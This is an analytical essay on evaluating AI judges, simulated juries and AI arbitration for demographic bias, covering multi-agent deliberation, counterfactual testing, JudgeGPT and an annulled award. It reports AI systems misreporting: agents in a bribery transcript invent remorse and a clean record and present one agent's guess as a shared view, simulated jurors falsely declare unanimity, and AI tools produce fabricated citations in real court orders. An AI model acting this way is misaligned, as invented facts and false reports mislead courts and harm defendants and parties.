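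Using language models in jury selection raises a different problem. An ABA Journal article is titled *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors who might be on their side*. Reeves and Yeykelis show how simulated jurors' votes varied with age, gender, education and race, and suggest that lawyers could use these patterns when choosing a jury. Wu notes that lawyers in most cases must give reasons for rejecting a juror, and that ethnicity, gender and unsupported LLM findings are not acceptable reasons. A lawyer could still act on the model's prediction and give the court a different reason.

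If the simulation wrongly predicts a citizen's opinions, that person loses a place on the jury because of views they don't hold. In September 2026, Lee and Stevenson wrote in The Jury Expert that lawyers already disproportionately remove Asian Americans from juries. According to their article's title, mock-jury research contradicts the stereotype that Asian jurors are passive. A model could easily have learned that stereotype from its training data, and a chart of simulated votes would make the stereotype look like a research finding.

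The smallest groups are the hardest to protect, because there are too few people to check the simulation against. Harrington and Stillwell left American Indian and Pacific Islander participants out of their ethnic comparison for this reason. A vendor with a smaller sample would be even less likely to notice that its model misrepresented these groups.

More accurate simulation would prevent some of these harms but could make others worse. A tool that correctly predicted small average differences between ethnic groups would give lawyers a stronger incentive to select jurors by ethnicity, although most of the variation is between individuals within each group. Accurate averages would not reduce the harm to excluded jurors.

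## Does deliberation among several agents reduce bias?

Courts use panels and juries partly so that no one person's prejudice decides a case, and Jiang and Yang give a similar reason for their bench of agents. Deliberation can cancel out mistakes that only one agent makes, but it is much less likely to remove a prejudice that all the agents share. Agents built on the same model probably share most of their prejudices.

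### Why a panel might be fairer than one judge

The case for a panel depends on four assumptions. The first is that members notice different things, so together they miss less. The second is that their mistakes are independent, so when one member is wrong, others are usually right. The third is that discussion lets those others correct the mistake. The fourth is that the final decision depends on what came out in the discussion.

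The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, shows how much independence is worth. If every voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time about whether a defendant is guilty. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

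0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, it would be right 90% of the time. But if the three judges always make the same mistakes, the panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Adding judges can make verdicts less accurate. If a prejudice makes each judge wrong in 70% of cases of a certain kind, a majority vote of three independent judges is right in only 21.6% of those cases, compared with 30% for a single judge.

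Prison terms are numbers, so a panel can average them instead of voting. Suppose three judges of differing severity sentence the scooter thief. The table shows how many months each would give.

| Judge | Majority defendant | Minority defendant, all three judges biased | Minority defendant, only the first judge biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Second | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Third | 15 | 17 | 15 |
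| Average | 12 | 14 | 12.7 |

Averaging the three judges' sentences evens out differences in severity, so the result no longer depends on which judge hears the case. But if all three add two months for a minority defendant, the average also rises by two months. If only the first judge does, averaging cuts the extra time to about three weeks, and using the median would remove it. A panel should therefore reduce inconsistency more than directional bias.

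### How many independent opinions does a panel of models hold?

Agents built on the same model have the same training and read the same case file. In AgentsBench they also run at temperature 0, so the differences between them come almost entirely from their prompts. If the model has learned to associate farmers with longer sentences, the lay judge and the professional judge are both likely to favor longer sentences for farmers.

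Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, tested a panel of this kind on a simpler task, deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the expert. Ji tried several rewrites of the role prompts, but the answers to 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under every version.

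Adding personas may not help much either. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), nearly 1,200 persona agents each rated pictures of city scenes. The same model without a persona, sampled five times per picture, matched human ratings at least as well. But *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) found that a majority vote across personas beat almost every individual persona at judging which stories were alike. Voting can apparently reduce errors specific to individual personas, but that doesn't show that it removes errors they share.

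Building a panel from different models helps less than one might expect, because even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore make a panel less diverse.

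Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, practically the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

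Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different companies made little difference, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Kohli estimates that human panels have about twice as many independent votes as model panels. But the "right" answer in this test was the majority opinion of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share could never count as an error, which makes the human panels look better than they are.

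Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, which was much better than the models' average of about 75% but below the best single model's 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong, but a majority vote of 15 independent voters with the same average would have been right about 98% of the time.

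None of these experiments measured prejudice against defendants, but their results make it more likely that models share such prejudice, because models that learn the same factual mistakes from similar training data could easily learn the same stereotypes.

### What discussion adds to a vote

A panel can vote or average without talking. To justify a discussion, its supporters need to show that it does better than that.

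*Debate or Vote* (2025) models a debate in which agents update their beliefs after seeing one another's answers. On average, an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, so most of the benefit of a panel comes from the vote. For example, suppose three judges are each independently right 70% of the time, and before voting, each adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the panel, possibly their own. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, because a copied answer is as likely to be right as the original. But because the judges now often repeat one another, the majority's accuracy falls from 78.4% to about 72%.

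Discussion should work better than copying if good answers spread more easily than bad ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that this can happen when agents state their confidence and those who are right tend to be more confident. Starting with more varied answers also helps, because the correct one is more likely to be among them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another theory in which debate can beat a majority vote under suitable conditions.

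Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Ji's panel. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those given with 60% to 70% confidence. The second round added little, since most of its arguments were close in meaning to those of the first. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single model's to 4.4 points below it, depending on the dataset. These figures don't isolate the effect of debate, because the single model was the smaller GPT-5 mini. On the dataset with the 8.5-point gain, a stronger single model beat the panel.

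Speaking order can matter too. On one set of scientific claims, Ji's panel was right between 73% and 81% of the time depending on the order, and the first speaker tended to pull the others towards the answer its role favoured. In a simulated court, this could give the agent that opens the discussion more influence than its single vote.

The most serious risk is that agents will lead one another to the same wrong answer. *POIROT* (2026) asked teams of agents to identify which member had caused a failure. When the agents read one another's self-assessments before voting, unanimous votes became more common in all nine combinations of model and task. In one combination, unanimity rose from 0% to 55% of cases, while accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. The agents had agreed to blame a colleague whom many of them mentioned, but who was usually not at fault. A panel of judges could converge on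 a stereotype in the same way.

### The bribery case in AgentsBench

AgentsBench has its agents propose sentences before they talk, which protects the first proposals from herding and lets readers see what the discussion changed. Jiang and Yang publish one complete transcript, about a land official named Liu who took 28,900 yuan in bribes and defrauded a developer of 300,000 yuan.

In this case, proposals of 60, 48 and 54 months led to an agreed sentence of 54, their average. The real court gave 58. The presiding judge proposed 60 months to deter others, and the second judge proposed 48 because Liu might be remorseful and might be a first-time offender.

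Jiang and Yang say the result demonstrates the strength of deliberation. But the lay judge had proposed 54 months at the start, and the discussion moved the presiding judge from two months above the real sentence to four months below it.

The transcript also shows the agents inventing facts. The case file mentions a confession, but not remorse or a clean record. In the opening proposals, Liu "may have shown" remorse. In the first round, the second judge states that he has shown genuine remorse and has no criminal record, and the presiding judge cites both points when reducing its figure to 54. Later the presiding judge asks whether Liu showed any specific remorse or returned the money. The file includes neither detail, yet the final summary states that he showed remorse at trial and that this was his first offence.

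Two of the agents cite their own statements as if a colleague had made them. Lay Judge Su, for example, notes that "Judge Zhang and Lay Judge Su" both mentioned remorse and calls this significant. This makes one guess look like the agreed view of several people.

Liu benefited from this mistake, but other defendants might not. If agents more readily imagine remorse in an official than in a labourer, they could treat it as a reason to give the official a shorter sentence when they discuss the case. Hu and colleagues prevented this in their own tests by telling the model to assume no remorse unless the file mentioned it.

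One case can't show whether discussion usually helps, and the paper's main results don't settle the question. The bench scored higher than a standard prompt, but it also used far more computation. The bribery transcript contains 15 passages of generated text, while the standard prompt produces a single number. Jiang and Yang don't compare the bench with an average of several separate answers, or with a single model that can reason at the same length. They could have isolated much of the effect of discussion without new runs by scoring the average of the three opening proposals in each of the 500 cases.

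### Twelve jurors who would not move

In other simulations, agents barely change their minds. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) recreated the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a young man accused of killing his father. Twelve agents received the film's evidence and personas based on its jurors, and they voted after every 12 turns of discussion. A run ended with a unanimous vote, or with a hung jury if three votes in a row produced no changes.

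Ersoz ran two models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, three times each under three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In the baseline, the prompts assigned jurors the film's opening votes, eleven for guilty and one for not guilty. A second condition kept those votes but told jurors to weigh all the evidence and change their position if a counter-argument was sound. The third assigned no votes.

| Condition | Vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Vote changes per run, Llama 4 Scout |
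|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Told to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. The exception was an acquittal by Llama jurors with no assigned votes. That jury needed only six changes of vote, so at least half its members must already have favoured acquittal at the first vote. In no run did a lone dissenter win over the other eleven. (Some agents, mostly Llama ones, falsely announced that the jury was unanimous, and a few wrote "THE END".)

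Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o is more rigid because it was trained more heavily on human feedback. This is possible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4o's training. The prompts may also explain much of the rigidity. One persona is "absolutely certain the boy is guilty" and the dissenter is unshakeable, so an agent that won't change its position is following its prompt. The study used one case and three runs per condition, and Ersoz calls it exploratory and reports no significance tests.

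The experiment is still relevant to bias, because one persona votes guilty purely out of prejudice against people from the defendant's background. In the film, the other jurors turn their backs on him during a bigoted speech. Nothing similar happened in the simulations. But the defendant's background was the same in every run, so the results can't show whether discussion made the jury less prejudiced.

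The contrast with AgentsBench is probably due partly to the kind of decision. Judges who want 48 and 60 months can compromise on 54, but jurors have no middle option between guilty and not guilty. How much agents influence one another also depends on the prompts, which in AgentsBench ask them to revise their sentences and work towards a consensus.

### Simulations that measure accuracy or agreement

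Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CyberJurors*, tested a simulated jury on a larger scale, using 6,000 disputes between buyers and sellers from e-commerce platforms that let volunteers decide such cases. Each dispute had been decided by 17 people, and the study simulated these jurors with a small Gemini model. The simulated jurors examine text, pictures and video, read the reasons of the jurors they "follow", and receive a summary of everyone's views before voting again.

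On the validation cases, one simulated juror using the full reasoning procedure agreed with the real outcome 67.3% of the time. Adding the jury raised this to 70.2%, and giving the jurors guidelines drawn from past disputes raised it to 72.5%. Sellers won 62.6% of all disputes, so a program that always sided with the seller would score about ten percentage points lower than the complete system.

The jury's gain of about three points combines the effect of 17 votes with the effect of discussion. The complete system also used about 17 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the single juror. In disputes that the real jurors decided by 11 votes to 6, the simulated jurors' independent votes gave the right result 36.8% of the time, and the full procedure raised this by 9.2 percentage points, to 46%. Those figures would fit 76 disputes, with 28 right before and 35 after.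 This is some evidence that discussion helps in close cases, although the guidelines may have contributed, and 46% is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

CyberJurors describes its verdicts as fair, but it measured agreement with human jurors, not equal treatment. It didn't vary the buyer's or seller's gender, ethnicity or wealth. Simulated and real vote counts also differed by an average of nearly five votes out of 17, so the system was better at picking the winner than at matching how the jurors split.

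*SAMVAD*, the Indian simulation, provides even less evidence about bias. It reports five sample cases with five adjudicators each, and measures how often they agree, whether they all take part, and how many of the case's keywords appear in their reasons. It doesn't compare the results with real verdicts or with a single judge, and it includes no counterfactual test. Letting the judge and the lawyers search Indian legal texts increased agreement, for example from 0.90 to 0.98 with one model, but five agents with the same prejudice would also agree. Two of the five sample cases have final agreement ratios of 0.90 and 0.95, which a single vote among five adjudicators can't produce. These figures may be averages, but the paper doesn't explain them.

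### Bias before and after discussion

A limited search found no study that measures demographic bias in a simulated court before and after deliberation, although one may exist. The closest test comes from emergency medicine. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had teams of five agents decide how urgently 120 real patients needed care. Each patient's file appeared in several versions that differed only in stated race. The researchers used five models and four patterns of communication, such as a ring in which each agent reads only its neighbours' answers.

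Before any discussion, changing the patient's race from Black to White altered the urgency rating in 6% to 11% of readings, and in most of those the Black patient was rated as more urgent. After discussion, the average gap was still in that direction in all 20 combinations of model and communication pattern, and in 13 it was at least as large as before. Which pattern widened the gap depended on the model, so no pattern reliably avoided widening it.

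The gaps were small, at most 0.069 of a level on a five-level scale, which is equivalent to moving about seven patients in a hundred up one level. Their consistent direction is more informative than their size, because the averaging example predicts a consistent direction when all the members share a bias.

Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias at the final step, where a model combines the agents' decisions. Instructing that model to be fair didn't help. Removing every mention of race from its input didn't help either, because race had already affected the numbers the agents passed on. No agent could detect the bias, because each received only one version of the patient.

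Showing different versions of the same patient to different agents and letting them discuss the case did help. When all five agents could read one another's answers in every round, the gap shrank by 67% to 94%. In the scooter case, some agents would read that the thief belongs to the ethnic majority and others that he belongs to a minority, and they would have to agree on one sentence. However, the reported reduction compares two different kinds of gap. For ordinary teams, the gap is between two final decisions. The mixed team makes only one decision, so its gap is between agents who saw different versions. The remedy also works only for traits that researchers can cleanly swap, and dialect is difficult to swap that way.

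Panels of different models are less predictable. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), groups of three models debated people's incomes and credit risks. The study measured the gap between the models' accuracy for men and for women, which is a form of imbalanced inaccuracy, not a counterfactual test. Debate reduced the gap by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit, but sometimes more than doubled it. In one group, three models with individual gaps of 11 to 12 percentage points produced a joint gap of over 13. Each test used fewer than 800 people, so some of this variation may be chance. Still, testing the models separately would not have revealed how biased the group would be.

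A fair-minded agent only partly protects a group against bias. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), an egalitarian agent debated the allocation of medical resources with a biased one. The egalitarian agent sometimes softened the biased agent's most extreme proposals but did not reliably make that agent fair. An outside source of information may work better. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied predictions of students' results, adding a conventional statistical predictor and a judge agent to settle disagreements. In one set of tests where only the prediction agent was biased, these additions cut the bias score by 74% on average. The benefit shrank when all the agents were biased, because more disagreements went to a biased judge.

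Researchers could run the missing courtroom test with existing tools by putting pairs of JudiFair files through AgentsBench and recording each agent's opening proposal and the agreed sentence. If the opening proposals average two extra months for a minority defendant and the agreed sentences add only one, discussion has halved the bias. If the agreed sentences also add two months, discussion has reduced the bias no more than averaging the opening proposals would have.

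## What a simulated trial can and cannot show about a real decision

A test of simulated judges shows how they decide cases from the files they receive. The result applies to a real court only if the files resemble what a judge sees, the cases resemble the court's caseload, any real judges' sentences used for comparison were right, and the court uses the model as the experiment did. The last condition usually fails because courts and arbitration bodies that use AI normally keep a person in charge, and the simulations leave that person out.

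### Facts that a judge has already settled

Most Chinese simulations take their facts from finished judgments, so a simulated defendant can do little except apologise. Wu complains that AgentsCourt's defendants often repeat phrases such as "once again, I am deeply regretful" for several rounds.

More seriously, the simulation leaves out the dispute about what happened. Suppose the police catch two men riding couriers' scooters, and each says he meant to return the scooter. The judge believes the man from the ethnic majority and convicts him of a minor offence, but disbelieves the man from the minority and convicts him of theft. Each judgment records the judge's conclusion as a fact. A model could sentence both men correctly on those facts, and swapping their ethnicity would change nothing. It would pass the counterfactual test, although the minority defendant got a longer sentence for the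 same story.

The model might also be biased in whom it believes, and this test would not detect that bias because nothing in the file requires the model to judge anyone's credibility.

Invented cases like Wu's keep the facts in dispute but have no real outcome. Documents that existed before a real decision, such as the charge, the witness statements and both sides' submissions, would be a better source but are harder to get. Wu notes that American public records also leave out jurors' profiles and defendants' detailed backgrounds, and that courts seal some information in criminal cases to prevent retaliation. Researchers would probably need a court's cooperation.

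### Which cases reach the test

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied judges in Pakistan. Pakistan does not systematically digitise its trial court judgments, so the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions from the judges themselves, who submitted them as part of a course. If the judges chose which opinions to submit, they may have picked their better work.

Publication can also distort the record. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, which examines how courts might use language models safely, points out that some parties and types of case barely appear in the published record. Uneven anonymisation may remove facts that explain a result but leave clues such as a postcode, an employer or a school.

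Benchmarks narrow the selection of cases further. LawBench leaves out life imprisonment and death sentences, so it can't test models on the most severe punishments. SimuCourt favours judgments that no appeal court overturned, where the first judge is less likely to have made a mistake.

A benchmark's mix of charges may also differ from a real court's. SimCourt's sentencing test has five cases for each of 40 charges, so each charge accounts for 2.5% of the score. If theft makes up a quarter of a court's caseload, a model that handles theft badly would lose little on the benchmark but mishandle a quarter of the court's cases.

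A model's training text may also include the published judgments for the cases it is tested on, a problem researchers call *leakage*. LawBench's cases come from a dataset released in 2018, before any of the models tested on them existed. SimuCourt reduced the risk for the models of 2024 by using mostly recent judgments, but the training text of a model trained in 2026 could include all 420 of them.

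Leakage makes a model look more accurate, and it can also hide a bias. Suppose a model would normally give a thief from a minority group two extra months but has memorised that the court gave 12 months in this case. It answers 12 months whether or not the file says the thief belongs to the minority group, so it seems accurate and unbiased, but it would add the two months in a new case. Researchers can check for this by changing a fact that should matter. If they make the stolen goods ten times as valuable and the model still answers 12 months, it has probably memorised the case.

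### When the court may be the one that is wrong

A difference between a model's sentence and the court's does not show which is wrong. If the court gave a minority defendant 13 months for theft and the model gives 11, the court may have been prejudiced, the judge may have had a good reason that the file omits, or the model may be too lenient with everyone. Agreement does not show that the sentence was fair either, because the model may have the same bias as the court.

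*Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* describes how this can turn into a feedback loop. Judges' biases affect their judgments, and models learn from the judgments. Courts use the models to draft new text, which later models then learn from. Outcome agreement would probably rise as this went on, since courts and models would produce increasingly similar decisions. The score would improve while the bias became harder to remove. (The correlation Hu and colleagues found between accuracy and the number of biased factors would fit this account, but it is too fragile to support it.)

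To find out whether the model or the court is wrong, researchers need a standard other than the original sentence. They could give the same file to many judges and change the defendant's ethnicity in half the copies. If the judges average 12 months for both versions, the original 13-month sentence probably reflected one judge's severity or prejudice. If they average 11 months for the ethnic-majority defendant and 13 for the minority defendant, the prejudice is widespread, and matching past sentences is the wrong goal.

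Later evidence, such as a DNA test, occasionally shows whether a verdict was correct. But these cases are unusual, so they are a poor sample of what courts decide every day.

### Courtrooms, countries and model versions

A model judge reads a file, while a trial judge also sees and hears the witnesses. This gives the trial judge more information, but a witness's accent, skin colour or clothing can also prompt prejudice. A text-only simulation might therefore make a model look fairer than it would be in a courtroom, or it might leave out evidence that would have corrected a mistake. The difference matters much less when the real proceedings also rely only on documents.

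A tool that works for one population may fail for another. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* describes *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about risk-assessment tools that prisons used for Indigenous prisoners. The developers had built and validated the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that the prison service had broken its legal duty by not checking whether the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. A model tested on Chinese theft cases would need a similar check before a court in another country relied on it.

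Test results also go out of date. In a study reported by Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Chen found that the same product might answer the same question differently a few months later. A court that tested a model in January could be using a different one by June without noticing.

Chen also found that irrelevant remarks could affect a model's answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable. Tests of bias could use a remark like this as a baseline. The time of the crime served that purpose by accident in JudiFair.

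### What only a simulation can do

The main advantage of a simulation is that it can decide the same case repeatedly with a single fact changed. No court can try the same person once as a member of the majority and once as a member of a minority, so researchers who study court records have to compare different people. If minority thieves get 13 months on average and majority thieves get 11, the reason may be prejudice, but it may also be earlier convictions, more valuable stolen goods or worse lawyers. Statistical adjustments can only account for differences that the records contain. A counterfactual test doesn't need these adjustments, because only the defendant's group changes between the two versions of the case.

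A model that receives two versions of a case separately, with only the name changed, will not recognise the second. Experiments with human judges can make nearly the same comparison, but a judge who has just sentenced a scooter thief will recognise the case when it returns with a different name.

A simulated trial can show that a particular version of a model, with a particular prompt, gives longer sentences to minority defendants in a particular set of case files. That result doesn't show that real courts do the same, even if the model learned from their judgments, because it also learned from a great deal of other text. It also doesn't show how much longer anyone would spend in prison if a court adopted the model, since that depends on what the judge does with the output.

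A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model in a test adds two months to a sentence because of ethnicity, anyone who wants to use it in court should have to explain why it would behave better there. A good result applies only to the traits, wording and charges tested. A test that used only names would have missed the dialect bias in Törnberg's models.

### How a reviewer can change the result

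Someone who reviews a model's draft can make the decision fairer or less fair than the draft was. If the reviewer simply compromises between the draft and their own opinion, the result is a weighted average:

final gap = w × model's gap + (1 − w) × reviewer's gap

A judge who would add two months to a minority defendant's sentence when working alone, but gives a model's unbiased draft three quarters of the weight, ends up adding half a month. An unbiased judge who gives the same weight to a draft from a model with a two-month bias ends up adding a month and a half.

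Reviewers may also correct drafts for some defendants but not others. Suppose a model proposes 12 months in half the scooter files and 18 in the rest, regardless of ethnicity. The reviewer thinks 12 is right but cuts the 18s to 12 only for majority defendants. Majority defendants then all get 12 months, while minority defendants average 15. The model had no directional bias and the reviewer never lengthened a sentence, but together they produced a three-month gap that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

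A more familiar danger is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestions uncritically. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* attributes it partly to time pressure and to software that lets users accept a draft with one click. The article also describes a safeguard reportedly piloted in Singapore's small-claims courts, in which the system withholds its suggestions until a person has written an outline.

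Human review has already failed in ordinary courts. According to the same article, two American federal judges had to withdraw and rewrite rulings after lawyers noticed errors that came from AI. In New Jersey, an intern's research with ChatGPT led to an order with fabricated quotations. In Mississippi, a clerk used the AI search tool Perplexity to draft an order that mentioned parties and allegations that were not part of the case.

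### How American judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who responded, 62% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. If none of the judges who did not respond had used AI in their work, the share of users in the whole sample would be 14%.

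Judges most often reported using AI for legal research (30%), followed by document review (about 16%). Nearly half said court administration had not offered them AI training.

The simulations mostly ask a model for a verdict or a sentence, so they provide little evidence about legal research tools. These tools don't propose a sentence, but they can influence one through the precedents they find. If a tool returned harsher precedents whenever a query contained a minority name, a judge could check every citation, find them all genuine and still give a longer sentence. Researchers could easily test for this by sending the same query with different names and comparing the sentences in the cases that come back.

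### What happened when judges received JudgeGPT

The best evidence on judges who work with a model comes from Pakistan. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and tested it with 1,559 volunteer trial judges, about half of the country's trial judges. For each question, JudgeGPT searches about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes.

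The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. In the largest, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it for judicial work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group of 182 took only the general course. Training on JudgeGPT greatly increased its use. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those who had the tool but took the general course.

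The main finding is that courts with more trained users resolved more cases. In a district where 20% of the judges had taken the JudgeGPT course, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average.

Pakistan reports resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues got this figure by comparing districts rather than the three groups. The districts differed in the share of their judges who took the course in the first wave, in spring 2024. That share depends partly on how many judges had volunteered, which was not random, although the analysis accounts for stable differences between districts.

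The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each resolved nearly a third more cases, or about 36 more a month for an average judge, who decides 115. Yet judges who took the course sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. The course may have improved their work in ways that the prompts don't capture, but part of the increase may have another cause.

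By the available measures, decisions did not become noticeably worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%. It will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It preferred the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges who took the JudgeGPT course and 42% for the control group. GPT agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But it may favour text that resembles its own, and some of the later opinions probably contained text from a GPT model.

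There is much less evidence on fairness. An LLM scored the language of each opinion from 0 to 3 for bias against women and for bias in favour of Islam, taking the outcome of the case into account. JudgeGPT had no detectable effect on these scores. But neutral language doesn't guarantee equal sentences, and Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out every form of bias in decisions. The control group also included AI users, since 55% of its judges described themselves as frequent users of generative AI in the follow-up survey.

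In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided what to do and wanted help carrying it out. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the decision, for example by asking which outcome was right or requesting a complete order with little guidance. Experiments on model judges are most relevant to this last group.

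A counterfactual test would have been easy to add, since more than 95% of the judges submitted at least one course assignment. One assignment could have asked them to sentence a defendant for the same theft, with the defendant's sex or religion varied at random. Comparing the groups' answers would have shown whether JudgeGPT increased or reduced unequal treatment.

### An arbitrator who reviews the model's draft

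The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that resolves disputes outside the courts, gives a model a more central role. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued only through documents, where both parties agree to use it. The association trained the system on its own past awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Any unfair pattern in the past awards could therefore carry over into the system's decisions.

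According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the model summarises both sides' claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The model then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews both, makes any changes and issues the final award. The parties never see the model's analysis or draft.

A losing party therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. The association says that a human always decides the case and that the AI mainly analyses and summarises. But Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying the whole concept is "to let the AI lead", with a human to review and validate the output. A record of how often arbitrators change the drafts, and for which parties, would show which description is more accurate.

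The association advertises cost savings of at least 35% and decisions 20–25% faster, but it gives no results on fairness. Even the time savings are uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports the association's estimate that cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a reduction of 40–50%. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026.

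Bloomberg Government reports that the association expects to extend the system to consumer and employment disputes, where a company with experienced lawyers often faces an individual who has never been through arbitration. A persuadable model would be a bigger problem there than in a dispute between two building firms.

### An award based on cases that don't exist

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) because it found that the human arbitrator had delegated the decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

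A care provider claimed about 1.2 million dollars from a public health body. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider gave notice of the dispute almost three years after the refusal to pay, and the contract allowed only 90 days. The award relied on one article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award, all of which the court found to be fictitious. The court had no expert evidence that the arbitrator had used AI, but inferred it from the invented references.

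The court objected to the arbitrator's process but did not find that the result was wrong. It rejected a separate argument that the award violated public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. A benchmark that measured only outcome agreement might therefore have scored the award as correct. The process mattered because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and people often discover that their first impression was mistaken only when they try to write down their reasons. Reading real decisions more carefully might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

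Under the ruling, arbitrators may still use AI for research or drafting, and the court suggested that minimal use, or use on a less important issue, might not justify an annulment. The court told the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

The judgment also lists bias among the risks of AI, but bias would be much harder for a reviewer to detect than a false citation. A reviewer can look up a case to check that it exists, but can't tell from a single draft what the model would have proposed for a defendant of another ethnicity. Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard against invented law but a weak one against unequal treatment, unless the reviewer also has counterfactual test results.

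### When the European rules apply

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI in the justice system as high-risk, as Suttle notes. This covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act lists them in Annex III, and the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

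The EU postponed these rules through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the main obligations for high-risk systems, in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. These include human oversight, so European courts have about a year to find out how well their reviewers perform it.

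### A test for a real court

Suppose a court is considering a model that would draft decisions in theft cases, with a judge reviewing each draft. The court wants to know whether minority defendants would be treated more equally with the tool or without it. The following test would help answer that question.

The court sets up the system exactly as it would use it, with a fixed model version, prompt, search tool and temperature. If the developer updates the model, the court repeats at least the parts of the test that don't need judges.

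Researchers draw 200 theft files at random from the court's recent caseload, including unpublished cases and ones that an appeal court later changed. All the files are newer than the model's training data. They contain only what the original judge had before deciding, so the judges in the test must work out what happened as well as choose a sentence. The cases are closed, so the experiment can't affect anyone's liberty.

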